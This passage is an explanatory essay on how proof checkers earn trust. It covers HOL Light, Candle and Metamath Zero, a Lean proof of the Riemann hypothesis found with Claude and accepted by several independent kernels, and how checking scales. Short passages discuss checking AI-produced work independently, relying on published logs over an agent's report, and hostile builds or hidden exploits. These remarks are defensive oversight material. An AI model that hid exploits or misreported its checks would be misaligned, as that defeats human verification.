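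In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of its own core. Gödel's limit prevents HOL Light from proving its own full logic consistent, so he proved the logic consistent without the axiom of infinity, and proved the full logic consistent using an extra axiom. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar (who later published the Collatz "disproof") and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so its soundness theorem extends to the machine code the processor runs, while con-leche's theorem covers only the source code. Candle's theorem still assumes correct hardware, and another proof assistant, HOL4, checked its proof.

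Carneiro's Metamath Zero simplifies the checker's work as well as its logic. A Lean proof may leave a long calculation for the kernel to do, but a Metamath Zero proof must spell out every step, including each unfolding of a definition. The checker never searches, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. In 2020 it checked the main Metamath library, a large collection of mathematics built on ZFC, in under 200 milliseconds. Carneiro aimed to verify the checker down to the executable file and use it as a foundation for trusting more complicated systems.

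Because these systems are simple, whoever produces the proof has more work to do, and neither can check a Lean proof without a translation. The new checker examines the translated proof, so the translator need not be trusted to get it right, but somebody must confirm that the translated theorem still means the same thing. For much of mathematics, a suitable proof at least exists. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves it. This equivalence does not limit how long the translated proof could be.

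### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as a Lean library of 175,187 files. There was no conventional paper for referees to read, so acceptance of the proof depended unusually heavily on checkers.

The statement was the easy part. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted:

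for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is none of −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

(The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.) Members of the community wrote a short challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche confirmed that the library proves this statement and four other theorems, including the corresponding result for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

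Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a log of the checks on the first day. The five theorems depended only on the three usual axioms, and the compiled copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The log gives these verdicts on the proof:

| Checker | What it read | Verdict on 20 November | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, through leanchecker | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | Not stated |
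| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all, five of them only with a higher step limit | Not stated |
| nanoda | Exported text | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Exported text | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Exported text | Declined | Not stated |
| Lean's kernel | Exported text | Still running | Not stated |

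The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support reflexive inductive types, whose elements can be built from functions that return elements of the same type. The proof contains one such type. A harness that treated "declined" as "rejected" would have reported that two verified kernels had refuted the proof. The five files that lean4lean at first failed to finish all contained long calculations.

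On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof, following Buzzard's four questions. By then, Lean's official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the export, and dozens of people had compiled the library and got the same export file.

AI was involved at nearly every stage. Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks on other computers, also with Claude Code. Nothing suggests that any of this went wrong, but someone who distrusts Claude should give more weight to nanoda, which is older than con-leche and has a different author. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published what others need to repeat the checks, including scripts, logs and file fingerprints, so nobody has to rely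 on the agent's report.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further test. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Comparator checked it with its full set of six kernels: two builds of Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One of the Lean builds has a hardened memory allocator, which makes the program stop when memory is corrupted instead of giving a wrong answer. All six accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

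The short version follows the same mathematics, so it is not a second discovery, but it is still useful evidence about the checkers. An exploit in the 17 million lines would have had to carry over into the rewrite, and 76,000 lines leave far fewer places to hide one.

### Beyond a billion lines

De Moura says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the largest projects. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million, and people have proposed mathematics libraries of over a billion lines.

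The export of the Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes as text, about 3.6 kilobytes per line of source, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. If everything grew in proportion, a library of a billion lines would produce a 3.6-terabyte file. con-leche would check it in a little over three hours on 64 threads, but would need about 3 terabytes of memory. nanoda would take about 27 hours on 80 threads. The time is tolerable for a single check, though not for a library that changes every day, and few people have a machine with 3 terabytes of memory.

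De Moura says Lean's developers are working on two remedies, binary export formats and incremental checking. A binary format would make the files smaller, but it would be as safe as text only if it contained no memory addresses.

Incremental checking would let an external checker skip whatever it had already accepted. The checker would have to trust its stored record of earlier results, which a hostile build might alter. con-leche's theorem covers an environment that con-leche has accepted as a whole. To keep this guarantee with incremental checking, its developers would also have to prove that the whole library still has a model after a new part is checked against such a record.
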